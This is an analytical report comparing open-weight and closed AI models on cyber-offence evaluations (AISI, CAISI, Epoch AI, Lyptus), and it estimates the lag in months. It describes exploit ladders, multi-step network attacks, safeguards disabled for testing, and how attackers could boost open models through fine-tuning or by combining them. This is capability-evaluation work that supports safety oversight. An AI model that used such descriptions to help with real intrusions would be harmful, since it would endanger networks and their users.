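V4-Pro is so much cheaper that the conclusion holds for that model despite these doubts. A lag in months shows when an ability becomes available in open weights, and the prices show that it can also become much cheaper. Low prices help an attacker who can tolerate many failures. One Opus run on the network costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs, but the extra runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

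### Whether the gap has narrowed

AISI presents the gap of four to seven months as narrower than its 2025 estimate of six to ten months. It has not said which open models the earlier estimate was based on, how many there were, or which closed models they matched. It also has not said whether the six-month and ten-month figures come from different models or from different kinds of test.

The institute describes the 2025 testing only as similar. It cites the older figure when discussing the narrow tasks, and it chose the 70 tasks to allow comparisons with the past, so the baseline probably comes from narrow tasks. If so, the network result doesn't belong in the comparison. The 2026 lags on narrow tasks are 4.3 and 5.0 months, both below the old range. That would make the evidence for narrowing stronger than the two headline ranges suggest, since those overlap between six and seven months.

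But if the 2025 figure includes attacks on networks, the case that the gap has narrowed is weaker. GLM-5.2's lag of 6.7 months on The Last Ones falls within the 2025 range, and V4-Pro's lag is at least 6.8 months. Only the results on narrow tasks would show a shorter lag.

The choice of models could also have exaggerated the change. In 2026, AISI tested two models that it thought might lead the open-weight field. If the 2025 group also included weaker models, the ten-month end of the range may come from those models, and the best open model may have trailed by only about six months. The improvement on narrow tasks would then be one to two months. A company's release schedule can shift a single lag by that much. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a month earlier with the same abilities, GLM-5.2's lag would have been 5.3 months instead of 4.3.

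AISI's public figures include no open-weight model released between October 2025 and V4-Pro in late April 2026, so they cannot show whether the gap narrowed gradually or all at once.

On narrow tasks, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were probably closer to the closed frontier than those AISI tested in 2025. But the evidence for this is two models and one unpublished range, which is too little to estimate how fast the gap is closing. Extending a straight line from the middle of the 2025 range, eight months, through the average of the two narrow-task lags in 2026 would have open models catching up completely in late 2027, but the evidence is too thin to support that forecast.

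Barry later put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, which does not show the gap continuing to shrink. Epoch AI uses a different mix of tests, so the estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July either.

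## Repeating the measurement as new models appear

A lag estimate needs updating whenever a stronger open or closed model appears. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, one day before AISI published its July estimate, and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model, which they updated on 12 August. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests they ran. The evaluation didn't include a lag in months, so the lags for Kimi K3 below are calculated from test scores and release dates.

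### The two tests of Kimi K3

Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, from 41 flaws, all from after 2023. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack it reaches. In the early stages, it triggers the faulty code and reproduces a crash. In later stages, it can read and write the program's memory at will, then take control of what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they choose.

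In *ExploitBench* (2026), the model gets the source code of the vulnerable version and ready-built copies to attack. It can rebuild and alter the code while experimenting, but its final attack must work on unaltered copies.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, so its lead over GLM-5.2 comes entirely from the lower rungs. The best closed models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the flaws on average.

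Earlier models showed a similar pattern. In *ExploitBench*, the Kimi and GLM models of the time stopped low on the ladder, as did Haiku, Anthropic's small closed model. Larger closed models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got past that point but mostly stopped at the next one. Only Mythos Preview regularly reached the top, on roughly 18 of the 21 flaws where it had reached the rung below.

The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack from the July estimate. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best US models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable finished it in six and seven runs out of ten.

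UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they gave no result on AISI's narrow tasks. The Kimi K3 test can therefore update only the network end of the four-to-seven-month range. CAISI also gave Kimi K3 a combined cyber score, using a method inspired by item response theory (which estimates ability and task difficulty together). This score has a wider error margin than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

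### Three lags from one set of results

Calculating a lag requires knowing which closed model Kimi K3 matched and when that model came out. The averages for the best US models cannot be used for this because those models are unnamed, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The table instead uses AISI's earlier results, which name models, and, for code execution, the results in *ExploitBench*.

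| What counts as a match | Closed model | Lag at Kimi K3's launch, 16 July | Lag at the planned release of weights, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 5.3 months | 5.7 months |
| First completed run of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | 3.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Regular arbitrary code execution | Mythos Preview, not yet matched | At least 3.3 months | At least 3.7 months |

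The right-hand column is the one to compare with GLM-5.2's lags, which also run to the day the weights came out.

The lag by average steps is the closest to AISI's own method. In April, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so Kimi K3's average of 17 is close to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 trailed by 6.7 months on the same network, so the lag of the best open-weight model had shrunk by about a month. This measure uses all ten runs and is the best guide to how far a typical attempt gets, but the single completed run noticeably affects it. If ten runs average 17 steps and one of them reached 32, the other nine averaged about 15.3, slightly below Opus 4.6.

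The lag by first completed run measures how much later the whole attack became possible with an open-weight model than with a closed one. That matters to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts. If Kimi K3 really finishes one run in ten, someone who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Kimi K3's one success in ten is weak evidence of its true success rate, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 45 per cent. The comparison with Mythos Preview, which finished three runs in ten in April, is no more certain. If the two models were equally good and finished four of their 20 runs between them, Kimi K3 would finish one or none of those four about 29 per cent of the time by chance. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 also changed by one run. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest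 models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two completed runs in ten, and AISI gave three in May.

Luck can also affect which closed model is used in the comparison. Opus 4.6 did not finish the attack in ten runs, but a model that finishes one run in 20 would fail all ten about 60 per cent of the time. If Opus 4.6 had finished once, the lag measured by first completed run would be 5.7 months instead of 3.7. Testers would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success from a model that finishes one run in ten.

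The zero on arbitrary code execution is much stronger evidence. A model that could do it on one flaw in ten would fail on all 41 flaws only about 1 per cent of the time. This comparison is the most useful for anyone worried about the most severe browser attacks, but it can't give a final figure for the lag. Kimi K3 matched only the weaker closed models, which rarely got that far either, so its lag behind Mythos Preview was at least 3.7 months and still growing.

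Of the three lags, only the one based on average steps should replace AISI's network figure, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 in the same way. That lag is 5.7 months, which is within the July range. The other two are better read as evidence on whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, a question AISI left open in July. Kimi K3 repeated part of that jump within four months, at a lower success rate, but showed no sign of the skill at the top of ExploitBench.

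### The closed frontier after April 2026

AISI's expert-level tasks also reflect the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, against 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Opus 4.7. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. The order of the top two means little, because AISI had measured Mythos Preview at 73 per cent a few weeks earlier.

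A closed model can also improve without a new name. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten, twice as many as the version it had tested in April. Measuring the lag behind Mythos Preview therefore requires choosing a version and a date to count from. An open-weight model's first completed run should be compared with the April version, but a model that finishes six runs in ten should be compared with the later one.

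By July, the best closed models could nearly finish The Last Ones, completing an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps. They could gain at most 3.5 more, so from then on open-weight models could narrow the gap on that network however quickly closed models improved. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

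AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the harder network, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and endpoint protection, software that looks for attacks on each machine. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login. It has to recover the research zone administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that can be reused to log in.

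AISI gave the models no hints. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the test's design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

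| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An open-weight model that caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail on Zero Energy too, even if it finished The Last Ones in nearly every run.

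The results probably overstate how easily the Astra models would break into a well-defended company. A fault in the network's router gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The network also had no security staff watching it, some of Windows' built-in protection was off, and its latest software updates were from before September 2026. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do without them.

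AISI has published no result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only the three OpenAI models in the table. AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out, but its blog listed no further cyber test of an open-weight model up to late October. Other testers have continued, including the security company Irregular, which found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

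If AISI tests an open-weight model on Zero Energy, the router fault will complicate the comparison. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the starting position in future versions. An open-weight model would then face a harder task than GPT-6 Astra did, and its lag would look longer than it is unless AISI also reran GPT-6 Astra on the corrected network.

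Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AISI's work suggests open-weight releases trail by "4-6 months", so open models will probably have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Counting four to six months from GPT-6 Astra's release in September gives January to March 2027, and counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's in mid-November gives mid-March to mid-May. The forecast assumes that open-weight models will take no longer to match a large jump than to match ordinary progress. Kimi K3's mixed record against Mythos Preview only partly supports that assumption, so it is sensible to allow for all of 2027.

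### Turning months into a difference in ability

AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks make it possible to convert a lag into a difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best closed model can complete doubles every d months. An open-weight model that trails by L months can handle the tasks that the best closed model could handle L months ago. Since then, the closed frontier has doubled L/d times, so

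ratio of task lengths = 2^(L/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the open-weight model can, and a lag of seven months means 2.8 times as long. But as recently as November 2025, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters.

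| Doubling time | Basis | Ratio at a 4-month lag | Ratio at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4.1 months | Shortest estimate when AISI left out any one model | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| About 2.9 months | The 4.7-month trend made 60 per cent steeper | 2.6 | 5.2 |

A seven-month lag with a doubling time of eight months represents about the same difference in ability as a four-month lag with a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the lag falls from seven months to four, the frontier might therefore be advancing faster while the gap in ability stays the same.

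The last row of the table adjusts the 4.7-month trend for a higher token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with the usual 2.5 million. Applying that figure gives a doubling time of about 2.9 months. This is a rough estimate because the 4.7-month trend covers more than the past year.

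Models can also complete longer tasks when they are allowed more tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the closed frontier's time horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. By the ratios in the table, a model four months behind would manage tasks of a little over an hour under the lower limit and about five and a half hours under the higher one. When AISI checked the July estimate, it matched the same closed models to the open ones under both limits, so the lag in months would stay the same while the difference in hours grew from about one to more than eight.

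These ratios depend on uncertain measurements. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. If those times are further off for long tasks than for short ones, the ratios will be wrong. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, which offers some reassurance.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Either way, the ratios of 1.8 and 2.8 are probably too low for an open-weight model that matches a closed model from before April 2026.

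AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If the task length that closed models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, the ratio of closed to open task lengths fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8, which would be a real gain for open-weight models. But if the doubling time for closed models has since shortened to about 3.2 months, the ratio barely changed. AISI's trend with 50 million tokens is steep enough to make that plausible, so the narrowing in months is not good evidence that open-weight models are closing the capability gap.

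## Checking the estimate against other measurements

Several other groups have used test scores to estimate the lag in months, and their estimates range from three to ten. Much of that spread comes from what each group tested and the date it counted from.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading US models across five fields. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on general ability and to Opus 4.6 on cyber. Based on the models' release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by 6.2 months on general ability and 4.3 months on cyber.

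Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months up to October 2025 on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. It later found a lag of four months on the same index for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its work on the subject, also reports lags from autumn 2026 of six to seven months on a cyber index and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

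Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested GLM-5, Z.ai's February 2026 model, on offensive cyber tasks. The model was 5.7 months behind, according to *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, combines 17 benchmarks and separates public ones from private ones.

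| Published | Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average from January 2023 | Best at each date | 3 |
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, from two outside datasets | Not named | 4–8 |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research, in *Import AI 452* | Offensive cyber tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | V4-Pro | About 8 |
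| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average from January 2026 | Best at each date | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | First to reach each score | 4–6 |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | First to reach each score | 8–10 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, four fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
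| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | Not named | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

### How CAISI puts every model on one scale

Averaging benchmark scores is a poor way to rank models, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few testers run every model on all of them. CAISI instead uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The approach treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the successes and failures.

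In the version CAISI chose, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In points, the formula becomes

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

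In May, V4-Pro had 800 points, Opus 4.6 had 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 1,000, V4-Pro's odds of success are 10^(−200/400), or 0.32, which is a 24 per cent chance. Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent chance. GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(260/400), or 4.5, which is an 82 per cent chance. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4-Pro's on every task, because the ratio in this formula depends only on the difference between their points.

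The method can also compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A solves 9 per cent of a set of equally difficult tasks and model B solves half of them. A's odds are about 0.1 and B's are 1, so B is about 400 points ahead. If B solves half of a second set that A never attempted, the formula implies that A would solve about 9 per cent of it.

To turn points into months, CAISI looked for the closed model with a similar ability. The match for V4-Pro was GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, 8.6 months before V4-Pro. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

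CAISI's margin of error for V4-Pro's ability is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 was also at about 800, the closed frontier gained about 460 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. A 28-point error would then change the estimated lag by about half a month, far less than the choice of tests can.

### Five months or eight for DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's narrow cyber tasks put V4-Pro's lag at five months, while CAISI's evaluation put it at about eight. The whole difference arises because AISI matched the model to Opus 4.5, while CAISI matched it to GPT-5, which came out 3.6 months earlier.

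GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index and Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so an open-weight model that matches one on general ability also matches the other. Its lag is 3.6 months longer if the tester counts from the release of GPT-5, the earlier model. The two closed models may still differ on cyber, so AISI may have had good reason to match V4-Pro to Opus 4.5.

The difference in subject matter also affects the estimates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 6.2 months on general ability and 4.3 months on cyber, so including other subjects lengthened its lag by almost two months. A similar effect on V4-Pro would explain about half of the difference between AISI's and CAISI's estimates.

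On cyber alone, both institutes matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, although they used different tests. AISI used its 70 narrow tasks. CAISI used ExploitBench, 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and results on two older benchmarks. This agreement is the best outside support for the lower end of AISI's July range. The match is approximate, however. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of the 285 challenges and Opus 4.6 had solved 46 per cent in May, a difference that chance could explain.

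CAISI also used test items that developers had not seen. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. CAISI reached a different answer, and its software tests show why. In SWE-bench Verified, which is public, models have to fix real faults in well-known programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they have to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language.

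| Test | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on the private one. Part of the difference between these gaps may be because PortBench is harder and leaves more room for the best models to pull ahead.

*How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across more benchmarks. It matches models much as AISI did in December, but at fixed scores, usually every five percentage points, instead of at each new record. The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. That comparison has weaknesses because some private benchmarks were partly exposed to developers and the team relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which data points to accept.

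CAISI's use of private test items better explains why its estimate differs from DeepSeek's than why it differs from AISI's, because AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing for which item response theory was designed. An exam board may have thousands of students answering a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI had 35 models and far more than 35 tasks, so its estimate of each task's difficulty depends on 35 results at most. CAISI says it chose the simplest version of the theory, with a single number for each task, both for its simplicity and because it predicts results well.

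The drawback of the simple version is that it gives each model only one ability score. V4-Pro scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition where Opus 4.6 scored 92, but 46 per cent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6 scored 63. One number can't represent both results, so the overall rating depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test in the published results, so it could count for as much as three mathematics competitions together.

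By July, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from the overall score, which makes it hard to compare V4-Pro's eight-month lag with GLM-5.2's six-month lag. The two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on the seven non-cyber benchmarks that both were tested on, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on cyber. Its lag is probably shorter partly because the score no longer included abstract reasoning, on which V4-Pro had done badly.

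V4-Pro's cyber score is also partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the capture-the-flag challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest, which gave the published figure of 32 per cent. This method assumes that tasks that are hard for other models are also hard for V4-Pro, so the figure is wrong by an unknown amount if V4-Pro is unusually strong or weak on the challenges CAISI skipped.

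CAISI is an American agency, so it might also have chosen tests that make Chinese models look weak, and outsiders can't check the private ones. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. They include public tests on which V4-Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6, and CAISI published those scores. CAISI and AISI also agree about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which is further evidence against a strong bias, at least in that field.

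Poor hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. *How far behind are open models* raises this problem for private benchmarks, whose owners often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret. CAISI avoided it by running V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, with the developers' recommended settings. It then checked the set-up by reproducing the developers' scores on a public science test. On mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

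### Why Epoch AI's general lag is shorter

Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, while CAISI estimates six to eight. Much of the difference comes from two choices in how Epoch AI counts.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To test for significance, it recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn benchmark results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

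This rule favors open models, since one that is probably slightly worse than a closed model can still count as its equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch AI's wording also implies that it starts counting later. AISI and CAISI count from the release of the closed model that the open one matched. Epoch AI counts from the last date on which no closed model scored higher than the open one, which can be months after that release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025), which scored 153.5. Its lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5's release. It is 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, if no other closed model passed 151.6 before then.

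Both starting points are valid. The time since GPT-5's release measures how long defenders have had access to that level of ability, and the time since the frontier moved past it is how long open models have been out of date. The count from release is more useful for planning defences, so Epoch AI's four months should be adjusted upward before it is compared with AISI's range.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. The second reason applies to any lag measured from a public release.

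The lag for the best open-weight model is also relevant only to users with the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Two more lags on cyber

Lyptus Research applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive security. It used seven benchmarks, with tasks that take a person from five seconds to almost seven hours, and built a new set of 291 tasks. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for these.

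According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, with a limit of two million tokens. The study found that the length of tasks the closed frontier could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and GLM-5's estimated lag is also 5.7 months. If both figures are right, GLM-5 could manage tasks about half as long as the closed frontier, or roughly an hour and a half.

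As with AISI's narrow tasks, the lag could depend on the token limit. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. Some of the increase may be luck, because the model got a second chance at only the tasks it had failed.

GLM-5 came out in February 2026, a period for which AISI has published no open-weight result. Lyptus' figure helps fill the gap between AISI's 2025 range of six to ten months and the five months for V4-Pro in April. It is just below the 2025 range, which fits a gradually shrinking lag. But Lyptus used different tasks and a different method, so its figure can't settle whether the change was gradual.

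Epoch AI's cyber index, from October 2026, is the only estimate in the table that includes GLM-5.3. A model that trails by six to seven months can still have serious cyber ability. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

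### Whether the gap is closing

The sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening, partly because they measured different abilities. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability narrowed between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability widened slightly, from three months to four.

Two other sources support the finding that the lag in general ability has grown. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. The charts in AISI's December report also show the lag rising after early 2025. However, the three findings aren't independent, because the LessWrong post takes almost all its data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, and both the post and AISI used METR's time horizons.

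Epoch AI's own comparison is also weak evidence of a trend. The three-month figure is an average over almost three years, while the four-month figure covers only five months. A short recent period can easily differ from a long average without any lasting change. Epoch AI also reported the gap as seven index points in October 2025 and eight in May 2026, but the scale changed in between. In October, Epoch AI described seven points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 2.7 points apart in the May data.

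For cyber, estimates from the narrow-task tests and Lyptus put the gap at 5.7 months for GLM-5, 5.0 for V4-Pro and 4.3 for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's index puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These four estimates come from three testers using different tests, so they don't establish that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again by the autumn.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a forecast that open models will soon catch up, or a claim that they are falling steadily behind. For most of 2026, a lag of roughly four to eight months, counted from the closed model's release, fits nearly all the results. The exceptions are the longest private-benchmark lags and Epoch AI's general figure, which is counted differently.

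### Biology and chemistry

None of the lags in the table measures biology or chemistry alone. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only to see whether the model would answer and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't measure how far the model's knowledge trails that of closed models.

CAISI's general science tests include questions in both subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On short-answer questions at the level of science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent, GPT-5.5 79 and Opus 4.8 80. The standard errors on the olympiad questions are about three points, so these differences are too small to give a reliable estimate of the lag.

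The closest thing to an estimate of the lag in biology comes from the non-profit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only "a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The statement does not separate the two subjects or name a closed model that GLM-5.2 had matched. It also does not specify whether the lag is counted back from GLM-5.2's release in June or from the release of the two closed models in April.

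The cyber lag is a poor substitute for the biology lag, because developers can change a model's ability in one subject without changing it in the other. For example, if the makers of an open-weight model filter dangerous biology out of its training data, its lag in biology will grow while its lag in cyber stays the same.

A tester could measure the biology lag by repeating AISI's virus-recovery experiment. Separate groups of volunteers would use the open-weight model and earlier closed models, until the tester found a closed model that helped people about as much. This would take far more work than a cyber comparison, where a computer can check whether a model has retrieved a hidden flag, because each model would need its own group of volunteers and experts to judge what they wrote.

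## What pushes the estimate up or down

Most of a tester's choices raise or lower the scores of open and closed models together. A choice distorts the estimated lag only if it affects one group more than the other, because the lag depends on which closed model the open one matches. Even a small uneven effect can matter, because it can match the open model to a different closed release and so change the lag by the full time between the two releases.

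### Prompts, tools and further training

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. In July, AISI wrote that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it made no special elicitation effort for them. That would make the estimated lag too long. AISI did not measure the effect, so "slightly" is a judgement.

Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break up a job, could have a large effect. AISI found in its December report that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40 per cent over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. Historically, a new model with a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation with a good one. The difference between good and minimal scaffolds had shrunk in AISI's latest data. Closed models also benefit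 from scaffolds, so the estimated lag is too long only if a better scaffold would have helped the open model more than the closed one.

One reason to expect that is that anyone with the weights can train the model further for a particular job. AISI often has no access to the services for fine-tuning closed models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3, launched about two months after GLM-5.2, has the same base model, and that Z.ai credits all of its gains to further training. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, so these gains show what a well-funded attacker might add.

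Testing models one at a time can also miss what open models can do in combination. The blog post *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports that, on a set of simulated break-ins, V4-Pro alone was no real advance for open models, but V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 together were an advance. An attacker can also combine closed models, but only while their developers monitor their use.

Signs of poor elicitation in the transcripts include badly formed commands and a model giving up early. To check for it, a tester can spend the same number of hours tuning the setup for each model, using practice tasks that don't count toward the final score, and publish the scores from before and after.

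### Token limits

A token limit most disadvantages models that need many tokens to do the same work. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found that GLM-5.2 outputs 43,000 tokens per task on the company's index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives enough detail to estimate how much lower a model scores if it needs more tokens than its rival. The success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubles, and AISI suggests that a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about five points per doubling. A model that needs twice as many tokens as its rival would therefore score about five points lower at the same limit, which is nearly four tasks out of 70.

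But a token limit can also hold back closed models and make the lag look too short. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

Plotting success against tokens shows whether the token limit is holding a model back. It is if the curve is still rising at the limit, but if the curve is flat, more tokens would add little. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of the network attack, so the limit probably doesn't explain its seven-month lag there. If Opus 4.5 was still gaining at 100 million tokens, a higher limit would make that lag longer. On narrow tasks, AISI's check with 50 million tokens already deals with the problem.

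Testers also count tokens differently. An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input grows quickly. In its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI counted output in full, new input at 23 per cent and total input at 2 per cent, with a limit of one million of these weighted tokens on its hardest tasks. A model that rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 500 steps takes in 50 million tokens, but this adds one million to CAISI's count. A limit of 50 million tokens at one institute may therefore allow no more work than a limit of one million at another.

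### Compressed copies of the weights

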